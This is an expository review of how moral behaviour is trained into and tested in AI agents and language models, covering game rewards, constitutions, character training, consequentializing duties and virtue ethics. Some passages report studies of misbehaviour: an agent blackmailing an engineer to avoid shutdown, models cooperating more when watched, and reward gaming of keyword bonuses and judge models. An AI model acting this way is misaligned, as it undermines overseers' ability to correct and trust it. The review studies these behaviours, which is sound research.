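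Whether the training carried over depended on two conditions. First, the training games had to be repeated public goods games. Suppose four players can put points into a common pot, which the program doubles and shares equally. Each point contributed returns half a point to every player, so the contributor loses half a point while the group gains one. Training on games between two players who can repay each other did not carry over. One possible reason is that a model can master those games by copying its partner's last move, while in a public goods game its choice affects several players at once and nobody can repay it individually. Second, the difficulty of the game had to match the model's ability.

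The 35% is the best result, not the average, and a developer would need to know beforehand which game suits which model. A badly chosen sequence of games can also backfire. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents played a series of increasingly hard games meant to teach cooperation, and their payoffs in the last one, a public goods game with punishment, fell by 27.4%. The study measured points earned, not harm done, so it doesn't contradict the 35% result, but it is a reason not to assume that practice in social dilemmas makes a model more cooperative.

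### Using a formula to write the examples

A formula can also train a model without serving as a reward. Lu and colleagues used one to solve dilemmas in advance, and then trained GPT-4o to imitate the solutions. Their moral formula comes from economics, where the imaginary person who follows it goes by the name of *homo moralis*:

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

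The second part expresses Kant's idea that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow, and κ (kappa) sets its weight. With κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish. With κ = 0.5 and the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, cooperating is worth 1.5 + 1.5p and defecting is worth 1 + 1.5p, where p is the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is therefore better by half a point for any p. The agent cooperates because it would do worse if everyone defected, not because it values the other player's points, which don't appear in the formula.

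The researchers generated 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, solved each one with κ = 0.5, and wrote out the calculation step by step. They mostly picked games in which an altruist or someone averse to inequality would have chosen differently, which makes it harder for the model to learn the wrong principle from the right answers. They trained a second version of GPT-4o on 400 solutions for a selfish player.

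To see what the models had learned, Lu and colleagues estimated which preferences best explained their choices in three kinds of game.

| | Kantian weight κ | Dislike of being ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Moral version (target) | 0.41 (0.5) | 0.44 (0) |
| Selfish version (target) | 0.17 (0) | 0.22 (0) |

The moral version's Kantian weight, κ, came close to its target, but the model also kept much of GPT-4o's original reluctance to earn more than the other player, which the formula does not include. The selfish version's κ moved away from its target, possibly because the two motives are hard to distinguish with this method when a player expects others to act as it does.

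Results from individual games show the same partial success. In one game, each player gets 45 if both cooperate, but a second player who exploits a cooperative first player gets 90 and leaves the first player 10. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so players would average 50 if everyone exploited. That is more than the 45 from cooperating, so even a strict Kantian would exploit. The moral version returned cooperation only 32% of the time in this game, down from 90% before training, and always returned it in the other five games. It had learned to respond to the payoffs, which GPT-4o had largely ignored.

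The trained models did less well in the ultimatum game, where the second player can accept or reject an unequal offer and rejection leaves both players with 10 points. When the offer was 15 points, both formulas favoured accepting. GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time before training, but the moral version accepted only 2% of the time and the selfish version never accepted. The solved examples used in training were all Prisoner's Dilemmas, and training on them made the model worse at following the formula in a different game.

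Lu and colleagues also tried describing the selfish or moral character in the prompt, without any training. Both descriptions produced high rates of cooperation that didn't vary properly with the payoffs.

Outside the games, the two trained versions differed in plausible ways. Both versions' answers favored driverless cars that save as many lives as possible, even at their passengers' expense. The selfish version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car if family members would ride in it, while the moral version's answers did not depend on who the passengers were. In a simulated market with two sellers, a prompt that hinted at collusion led all the models to set prices above the competitive level. The moral version raised prices least, and untrained GPT-4o set prices close to a monopolist's.

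### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the choice

An and Du wanted a model to apply a moral theory to cases it had never seen, and to explain its choice in that theory's terms. They used 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, worked through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and An and Du treated its choices as the correct answers for each theory. In the soldier's case, the utilitarian answer was to kill, and the other two were to refuse.

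They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, for each theory. An answer that matched the theory earned 3 points, one that did not lost 1, and an unclear one lost 3. The model also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that came from a list associated with the theory, up to a limit of 2 points. Because of this limit, a wrong answer could earn at most 1 point in total, less than the 3 points for a right answer without any of the listed words.

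Training used 119 cases in which the three theories disagreed, and testing used 50 others. The scores show how strongly a model leans towards each theory compared with the other two, and each row adds up to about 1.

| Training | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before moral training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

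The deontological score rose by 0.450 and the utilitarian one by 0.757. Training on virtue ethics never raised the score above its starting value of 0.586.

An and Du calculate these scores by measuring how often the model's choices agree with each theory and then applying a formula that magnifies the differences, so the scores are not percentages of cases. The degree of magnification depends on a setting called the temperature, which must have been below about 0.24 to produce the published scores. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that agreed with virtue ethics in 60% of cases and with each of the other theories in 50% would score 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, very close to the untrained model's scores. The untrained model's bias towards virtue ethics, which An and Du call strong, may therefore have been slight.

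They also report each model's best score at any point in training, measured on the same 50 test cases. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then declined, so a developer without those test cases would not have known when to stop training. The score rose enough to suggest that the model learned something general, but 0.657 is an optimistic figure.

An and Du suggest that virtue training failed because the model already favoured virtue ethics. That explains at most part of the failure, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement and the score fell during training. Training may also have failed because the question they gave Claude for this theory, what kind of person one should be, produces answers with less of a pattern to learn than a count of benefits or a list of duties. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

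Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used a second language model to score reasoning instead of a list of words, which is a crude measure. The trained model played the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat and explained its moves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the explanations from 0 to 4, based on whether the reasoning was sound, kept to duty-based ethics and supported the move. Singh compared this with a reward for the action alone, of the kind Tennant and colleagues used. Few studies directly compare a reward calculated by a formula with one based on a standard written in words.

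In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, the two rewards had nearly the same effect. In 30 short stories with a choice of four actions, both made the model's choices slightly more ethical by Singh's own ratings. Both also unexpectedly lowered its accuracy, from 78.0% to 66.5%, on 200 questions about whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable. A copy trained only on game payoffs scored 77.5%, so the moral part of the reward caused the drop, not practice at the games. The two smaller models in the comparison, with eight and nine billion weights, did not lose accuracy. Singh does not explain why a model that became more cooperative judged ordinary moral questions less accurately, but a developer who tested only its cooperation would have missed the change.

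When the model had two billion parameters, the judge gave almost every explanation the same score, so the reward could not improve the model's conduct. Singh concludes that the model learned to talk morally instead of acting morally. The nearly constant scores explain why its conduct did not improve, but they are weaker evidence that it learned to talk morally. In larger Gemma models, the scores varied more and the judge's reward matched the action reward, though this trend is based on three models.

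### Traits described in words

Commercial developers mostly describe the character they want in ordinary language and let a model apply the description. The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticises its own answers against written principles, and it also compares pairs of answers, choosing the one that better fits a principle. These comparisons replace human rankings in training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Character Training* that even the single principle "do what's best for humanity" is enough to shape behaviour.

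Developers have since extended the method from judging single answers to forming a whole character. They do not publish the details, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a "loving" one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one, and trained three small models on each list in two stages:

1. A larger model answered a set of prompts while following the statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. Training then made the small model prefer the first kind of answer.
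2. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trained on these texts.

The researchers tested the result by letting a model choose which of two traits to adopt, such as pedantic or supportive, without naming its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such trials, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often the model preferred them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character, so the same short description had led different models to similar preferences. The second stage of training also made the characters more stable. When a conversation began with an ordinary answer from the untrained model, the fully trained models returned to character more reliably than models that had completed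 only the first stage.

These tests measure manner more than conduct. Asked where to buy steroids, the original model and several trained characters all declined to help, each in its own tone. A model can consistently use gentle words and still give advice that harms the user. The loving character is described as validating feelings and offering hope, which does not rule this out. Maiya and colleagues found that a model trained to put human flourishing first was less prone to flattery than the loving one. They also warn of circularity in their tests, since a model judged the results. The same model had supplied the first-stage answers, so its judgements may have reflected its own version of each trait.

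Companies now publish the descriptions they train their models towards. OpenAI's Model Spec lists the behaviour the company wants from its models. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and character that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and states that it directly shapes the model's behaviour through training. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the constitution replaced a simpler list of principles and is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

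Some evidence suggests that explanations work better than examples alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional situations where an agent with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut the agent down. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

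| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Model resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| Model resists and explains its values | 3% |

The model behaved well in every example in both sets, so the improvement from 15% to 3% came from the reasons. In a third set, users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, and the model replied in line with the constitution. This set contained no temptations for the model, but it was about as effective as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size. Its effectiveness depended particularly on a step in which Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant passage of the constitution at hand. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

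In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In most of this training the model imitated written examples and received no reward, and none of the training rewarded a formula. Kutasov and colleagues work for the company that makes the model, and they tested a few staged situations. They also found that the model's account of Claude's beliefs differed from its account of its own, so it had not fully adopted the character described. Anthropic likewise acknowledges on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document's ideals.

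Similar evidence comes from an independent study described in Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), which broke the constitution down into 205 rules. Newer models, trained on the document, broke the rules much less often than older ones, though they still sometimes made up data. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the constitution. Some of the rules also conflict. A model told to lie has to break either the rule about honesty or the one about following instructions.

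### Transparency, reach and gaming

A reward formula is easier to check than a written description because anyone can calculate which moves it favours, though only testing can show what a model has learned from it. A constitution of some 30,000 words is easy to read, but nobody can calculate what it implies when honesty and obedience conflict. That depends on the model applying it, and may change when the developer switches models.

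Descriptions of a virtue apply to many more situations than payoff formulas do, since a judge model can score a letter of condolence for kindness without any payoffs. If the result of *Pedagogical Games* holds up, designers could train on games and rely on the effect to spread to situations without payoffs, but they would have less control over where it spreads. The method of Lu and colleagues might also help in these situations, because a formula can produce worked examples in words, though the method's failure in the ultimatum game shows that the examples have to cover more than one kind of situation.

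The two approaches also differ in how a model can game them. A model that can only answer "cooperate" or "defect" can game a payoff formula only by exploiting a flaw in it, as when the equality agents ended up defecting against each other. A judge scores prose, which can earn a high score without being right. Singh lists length, cautious phrasing and the names of ethical theories as features that a judge might reward whatever the model does. The model may also drift towards the judge's moral opinions, which that study did not compare with human ones. An and Du limit the keyword bonus so that a model cannot make up for a wrong choice by using the right words. But a model that has made the right choice can still raise its reward from 3 points to 5 by using seven words from the list, whether or not they have anything to do with how it chose.

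## Testing whether an agent acts on consequences or follows norms

Classifying a reward as consequence-based or norm-based does not show how the trained agent decides. Tennant and colleagues rewarded a language model for the total payoff, a consequence-based reward, but the model kept cooperating in a game where cooperation lowered the total, which looked like obedience to a rule. The classification covers only what the reward formula refers to, so an assessor also has to ask what the training method does with the formula and what the finished policy responds to.

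### Breaking a norm once to avoid breaking it twice

Suppose a designer gives a customer-service agent a reward of −1 for every lie and 0 for anything else. This reward is norm-based, but training maximises the return, so it pushes the agent to minimise its own lies, present and future.

The agent picks its replies from a menu. If it tells the truth now, the next two menus will contain only lies, and if it lies now, they will contain honest replies. With a penalty of 1 per lie and a discount factor of 0.9, lying now incurs a penalty of 1, while the two later lies incur 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The best policy is therefore to lie now, although the designer meant to forbid lying.

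Discounting adds a second distortion because it reduces the penalty for later violations. Two lies seven and eight steps away carry a total penalty of 0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91, so the agent would accept both to avoid a single lie now, which carries a penalty of 1. It would even accept an endless run of lies starting 22 steps from now, which carries a total penalty of 0.98. With a discount factor of 0, the agent would never lie now to prevent later lies, but it would also do nothing to avoid situations where lying is the only option.

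An agent faces this trade-off only when keeping a norm now makes later violations unavoidable or more likely. The trade-off never came up in the two-player games of Tennant and colleagues, because an agent in those games can avoid every later penalty by cooperating from the next round on.

### Can any duty become an outcome?

Philosophers call what the designer did with the lies "consequentializing", which means restating a duty as a claim about which outcomes are better. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe for doing this, which is to take the features of an action that are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences". For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise is counted as a bad consequence.

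The recipe must specify whose violations count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Intuitively, he should keep his promise, even though two broken promises are worse than one. The usual solution is to rank outcomes from Abe's position, giving his own promise more weight than other people's. A reward that penalises only the agent's own lies has the same effect, since the agent gains nothing by lying to stop others from lying.

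Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the method works for any plausible theory. Brown disagrees because, if consequentialism means that everyone ought to maximise one thing, the good, it cannot accommodate theories that give different people different aims, as in Abe's case. It also cannot accommodate a theory on which sometimes every available option is wrong, because one of the options always ranks highest.

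It also conflicts with some theories that accept less than the best. Suppose an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. Among options worth 100, 80 and 120, the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the option worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 is right in both cases, so a single ranking would have to place it above the option worth 80 in the first case and level with it in the second, which is impossible.

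Reward designers have more freedom than Brown's definition allows. Each agent can have its own reward, so their aims can differ. The state can include the list of available options, so a designer can give a reward of 1 for any option worth at least 80% as much as the best one. Real dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, remain a problem because a return can rank the least bad option first but cannot also mark it as wrong.

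Philosophers disagree about whether the customer-service agent's trade is a mistake. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) considers someone who could kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. It rejects the view that she may minimise her own violations, and defends a constraint that depends on the time as well as the agent. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* argues the opposite, that people have a duty to violate some rights now if they would otherwise violate more later. A designer who accepts this argument can still sum penalties, but without discounting them, and a designer who rejects it needs a different method.

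### Constraints, filters and strict priority

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how one can restate an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. An infinite penalty is useless as a training signal, because any policy with some chance of lying has a return of minus infinity. A policy that lies once a year would get the same return as one that lies all day.

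A hard constraint can instead limit the expected number of violations, and the agent then maximises its task reward within that limit. If the limit is zero, the agent may not lie, however large the reward. But in the menu example, both courses of action include at least one lie, so no policy satisfies the constraint.

The supervisor programs described earlier filter one action at a time, so they block a lie regardless of its later consequences. They do not keep the agent out of situations where every option breaks a norm. In those situations, the supervisor in Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (2023) permits a looser set of actions. If that set includes actions with higher rewards, the agent has an incentive to seek out such situations.

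Ghasemi and Crowley object that systems of rules and filters work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations, and that they guarantee compliance without building lasting habits. The second objection matters for testing because an agent that has never lied may start lying as soon as someone removes the filter, if the filter was all that prevented it.

Under strict, or lexical, priority, the agent compares violations first and uses its task reward only to break ties. Dreier suggests this for absolute bans. No amount of task reward can then outweigh a lie, but the agent may still lie now to avoid two later lies, because the lie now counts as 1 and the two later lies together count as 1.71. To prevent this, the designer has to rank avoiding a violation now above avoiding any later ones.

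| Method | Lies for a large enough task reward | Lies now to avoid two later lies | When every option is a lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty added to the task reward | Yes | Yes | Picks the highest return |
| Filter on present actions | No | No | Needs a fallback |
| Strict priority, all lies counted | No | Yes | Picks the fewest discounted lies |
| Strict priority, present act first | No | No | Lower-ranked aims decide |

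### A game that separates the explanations

These differences are between the best policies for each objective. An agent may have learned a different policy, and its behaviour in the training game is often not enough to tell. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that maximises the total payoff and an agent that is kind to everyone both always cooperate.

An assessor can tell them apart in four steps:

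1. List the explanations that fit the agent's behaviour so far.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts in new situations, and keep the situations where the predictions differ.
3. Change the payoffs while the names and descriptions of the acts stay the same.
4. Change the names or descriptions while the payoffs stay the same.

The following game is suitable for the third step, because it reverses the usual advantage of cooperating.

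| Moves | Payoffs (agent, other) | Total | Equality reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 0, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both defect | 4, 4 | 8 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the two players' total points should defect, because that raises the total from 2 to 3 against a cooperator and from 3 to 8 against a defector. A kind agent cooperates even with a defector, though it then loses 4 points and the other player loses 1. An equality agent matches the other player's move. A conditional cooperator copies the other player's move from the last round.

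This game alone cannot distinguish a selfish agent from one that maximises the total payoff, because both defect throughout, so the assessor also needs the Prisoner's Dilemma. The equality agent and the conditional cooperator act alike if the other player always repeats its last move. They act differently if the other player cooperated last time but has now openly committed to defecting. The next table gives the predictions for agents that look one round ahead, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

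| Explanation | Prisoner's Dilemma, other keeps cooperating | Prisoner's Dilemma, other keeps defecting | New game, other keeps cooperating | New game, other keeps defecting | New game, other cooperated but will now defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises the total | C | C | D | D | D |
| Selfish | D | D | D | D | D |
| Kind | C | C | C | C | C |
| Seeks equality | C | D | C | D | D |
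| Conditional cooperator | C | D | C | D | C |

Every row is different, so five situations are enough to distinguish these five explanations if the agent behaves consistently. As far as its published results show, the language model trained on the total payoff would fall in the "kind" row, although its choices also depended on the words used for the two moves.

No test of this kind can show in general that an agent follows norms rather than acting on consequences, because any behaviour maximises some reward, such as one that gives 1 for doing exactly what the agent does. The question has a definite answer only once the assessor specifies which consequences count, which here are the points in the table.

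### The retention score

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a single number for how well a trait survives a change. The assessor first chooses a signal X between 0 and 1 for each action, such as 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a lie. The trait score T is the average of X over the situations the agent encounters. The retention score is then

ρ = T after the change / T at baseline

The change can be a reversed incentive, a different partner or a new context. If a delivery robot gives way in 90 of 100 encounters, and in 72 of 100 after its owner starts rewarding it for speed, its retention score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. Ghasemi and Crowley interpret a high score as a sign that the disposition has outlasted the original incentives.

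The ratio does not show how strong the trait is. A robot that gives way 10% of the time and then 8% also scores 0.8, and one that stays at 10% gets a perfect 1. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. Assessors should therefore report both trait scores along with the ratio.

The choice of X is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an assessor moves two agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the new game. If X is 1 for cooperating, the kind agent scores 1 and the agent that maximises the total scores 0. If X is 1 for the move that gives the higher total, the scores are reversed. Both agents have kept their principle, but only the one whose principle matches the assessor's choice of X scores 1.

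An agent can also influence which situations its average score is based on. Deontological agents that choose defectors as partners, as they did in the population experiments, have few chances to defect against a cooperator, so they could score high on compliance without having resisted any temptation to do so. An assessor can prevent this by placing every agent in the same set of situations.

### Language models under a change of wording or story

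To test a language model, an assessor first has to know how much its answers vary when nothing important has changed. In *Incoherent by Design*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave four moral scenarios to three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote three versions of the question for each scenario and ethical theory, translated the answers into formal logic and checked whether the answers contradicted each other.

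The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, represents seven of nine pairs of answers in a single scenario about lying to a mother with dementia. Across all four scenarios, the rate was 25% for duty-based questions and about 19% for utilitarian ones (the paper prints 22%, which does not match its table).

Even these rates are probably too high. One version of the dementia question asks whether the lie is right and another asks whether telling the truth is right, so the versions differ in more than wording. Nokhiz and colleagues work through an example in which one answer makes the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and the other requires weighing honesty against harm. They count this as a conflict, but a person could hold both views. The study also examines what models write about morality, not how they act.

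*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, from May 2025, found much steadier behaviour in its test, MoralSim. Models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, with and without a story that made cooperation the ethical choice, such as reporting earnings truthfully to a business partner. Rephrasing two of the prompts changed the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.8 percentage points on average, so MoralSim can show more about what happens when the description of an act changes.

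| Model | Cooperation without a story | Cooperation with a moral story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The story raised cooperation in all nine models, so none of them responded to the points alone. But all nine still responded to incentives, cooperating less when a low payoff could end the game early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour depended more on whether its opponent cooperated than on any other factor.

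Most models cooperated most in the story about the business partner and least in one about users' privacy, even though violating privacy harms people outside the game. This fits a norm of keeping agreements better than a concern for everyone affected. However, the experimenters suggest that the results differ because the players are partners in the first story and competitors in the second.

### When the stakes disappear

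A stricter test removes every good consequence of the supposedly moral act. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) ran such a test with five newer models. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability the players know in advance.

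A player who contributes an equal share of the target gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 36 units on average when the risk is 10%, and only 4 when it is 90%. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%. At zero risk, contributing costs the player money and helps nobody.

The table shows the average contribution per player when six copies of a model played together. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered. Retention is the contribution at zero risk divided by the contribution at positive risk.

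| Model | Risk of 10% or 90% | No risk | Retention | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 0.98 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
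| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 1.07 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

In this test, a high retention score indicates inflexibility rather than virtue. Four models kept contributing when there was nothing to protect, and their scores are close to perfect. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model to stop when its contributions became pointless, scores zero.

Huynh and colleagues call the pattern a default, which fits better than "norm". Neutral wording alone did not remove it, but once the goal was stated, two of the four models contributed almost nothing at zero risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes its share at a 10% risk, but not why it contributes at zero risk.

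The models' answers to questions poorly predicted how they played. When asked in separate prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. A test that relied only on their answers would have wrongly concluded that they adjust their contributions to the risk.

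In games against five fixed programs, the programs' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the risk explained at most 5%. Some of these games were decided before the last round because the pool had reached the target or no longer could. After that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed another 8 to 16 units on average. Some of these later contributions may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt did not show the running total.

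Tests with copies of the same model did not reveal another weakness. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B player replaced a Gemini player, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin.

### When observers and partners change

People often behave better when others are watching, so an assessor should also compare public with anonymous play. In February 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. Groups of ten played a public goods game in which each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every player. In some groups, one or two players were "anchors", simple programs that always contributed everything.

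When contributions were anonymous and there were no anchors, the share that players contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. Making each player's contribution public had about the same effect as one anchor.

After ten rounds, each model played a single game with nine strangers and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its earlier beliefs. Overall, players from groups with anchors were no more generous than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lot, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had complied with their surroundings rather than adopted a norm of cooperation.

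The test simultaneously gives the model new partners, removes the anchors, erases most of the model's memory and eliminates any chance of later repayment. A conditional cooperator might also give less under these conditions, so a drop in contributions does not show that the earlier cooperation was selfish.

GPT-4.1 cooperated unusually strongly in public groups with two anchors, which Hu and colleagues call a "chameleon effect". They argue that the model was feigning altruism under scrutiny, and that its return to selfishness afterwards confirms this. Their results are evidence against that interpretation, because GPT-4.1 players from these groups gave more to the strangers than other GPT-4.1 players did. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a "mask" that stayed on, but the same result would occur if the model had picked up a norm from the group. An experimenter could test between these explanations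 by keeping the partners and the game the same and changing only whether the others can see what the model contributes.

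## Whether a rewarded trait is a virtue

An agent can pass every behavioural test and still lack the virtue its reward is named after. In virtue ethics, whether a person is kind depends on what they notice, why they act and how settled the tendency is, as well as how they behave. Critics of moral rewards argue that no formula can produce these further qualities. Their arguments are strong against some designs and weak against others.

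### What Aristotle required

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sets three conditions for acting justly or temperately. The agent must know what it is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. He compares this with grammar. Someone can produce a correct sentence by chance or at someone else's suggestion, but a grammarian produces it from their own knowledge. Virtue requires more than a skill does. A well-built house is good whatever the builder's motives, so a builder needs only knowledge, but a just act doesn't make a person just unless they also meet the other two conditions.

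Aristotle's word for moral virtue, *hexis*, means an active condition that a person maintains, not a passive habit, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts a virtue with the habit of drinking tea. An honest woman tells the truth, but she also prefers honest friends, dislikes deceit, and is distressed when people close to her cheat. The entry therefore calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue after seeing a series of similar actions, especially without knowing their reasons. The same caution applies to a learning agent that chooses "cooperate" for ten thousand rounds.

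Aristotle places each virtue at a mean between two opposite vices, where a person of practical wisdom would place it. This mean is not simply the midpoint. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer will not automatically order six, which might be too little for the champion wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner.

Practical wisdom is the ability, gained from experience, to see which features of a situation matter and to know how to do real good. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of someone without it is a nice child who means well but often harms people because he doesn't know what benefits them. The agents in Stenseke's island simulation also lack it, because their courage is a single number that doesn't depend on who is drowning.

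### Why kindness may not fit a formula

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) uses kindness to argue that nobody can write down what virtue requires. He describes a kind person as someone who reliably sees what each situation calls for. Usually this means paying attention to other people's feelings, but when sparing one person's feelings would violate another person's rights, a kind person has to recognise that the right matters more. Kindness therefore includes the sensitivity to rights that makes someone fair. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all.

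If so, a designer cannot finish a formula for kindness and then start on fairness. Suppose a program allocates an office meeting room and its reward is the total gain to the people affected. Anna badly wants the room, which Ben has booked. Moving Ben would give her 5 points and take 2 from him, so the program moves him. The designer decides this is unfair and adds a penalty of 10 for overriding a booking. A week later a colleague faints, and Anna needs the room to look after him. Moving Ben would now bring a gain of 9 and a loss of 2, but the penalty reduces the total to −3, so the program refuses. The designer can add an exception for emergencies, but must then define an emergency.

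McDowell thinks that however subtle a person's rules for virtue are, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong to that person. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their mind, because no formula captured their view in the first place.

McDowell also denies that virtuous people decide by weighing. When a courageous person sees that she must stay and help, the danger stops counting as a reason to leave, rather than being outweighed. Someone who has to overcome the temptation to run shows only strength of will, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue. Most moral rewards, by contrast, are weighted sums, which trade one consideration against another. The official trained with a loss term, for instance, became less likely to refuse a bribe as the bribe grew. Giving honesty strict priority would prevent this, but McDowell holds that no ranking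 fixed in advance suits every situation.

Part of this argument depends on McDowell's view that a virtue leads only to right conduct. On a less demanding view, kindness gives an agent one reason among several, and a formula can describe that one reason correctly. Separate rewards for kindness and fairness fit this view. The difficulty returns when someone has to decide which reason should prevail.

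McDowell's argument also concerns principles that people can state. A neural network links situations to actions through its weights, and usually nobody can state the principle behind them. McDowell gives no reason why such a network could not respond to each situation as a kind person would. His argument does count against using a fixed formula as the only source of correction, because training then pushes the network towards the formula's answer even when that answer is wrong.

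### Rules that use the names of virtues

Critics argued that virtue ethics cannot guide action because it lacks a code. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse replied that it yields plenty of rules, which she calls v-rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the names of vices are especially useful. It lists dozens, including feckless, tactless, grudging and vindictive, each of which identifies a specific way of going wrong.

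These rules guide people who already understand the words in them. Someone with no sense of tact learns little from being told not to be tactless. Hursthouse therefore answers the complaint that virtue ethics gives no guidance, but she does not supply a code that settles every case and that anyone, virtuous or not, can apply correctly. According to the encyclopedia, the early virtue ethicists thought such a code was impossible.

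V-rules don't help an agent trained on payoffs, because payoff tables have no entry for tactlessness. They are much more useful with language models. A judge model can decide whether a letter is tactless, and developers train models on written characters and constitutions that work in much the same way. This approach depends on the judge applying such words correctly. If the judge mistakes flattery for kindness, the model it trains will too, and people can discover the error only by checking the judge's verdicts case by case.

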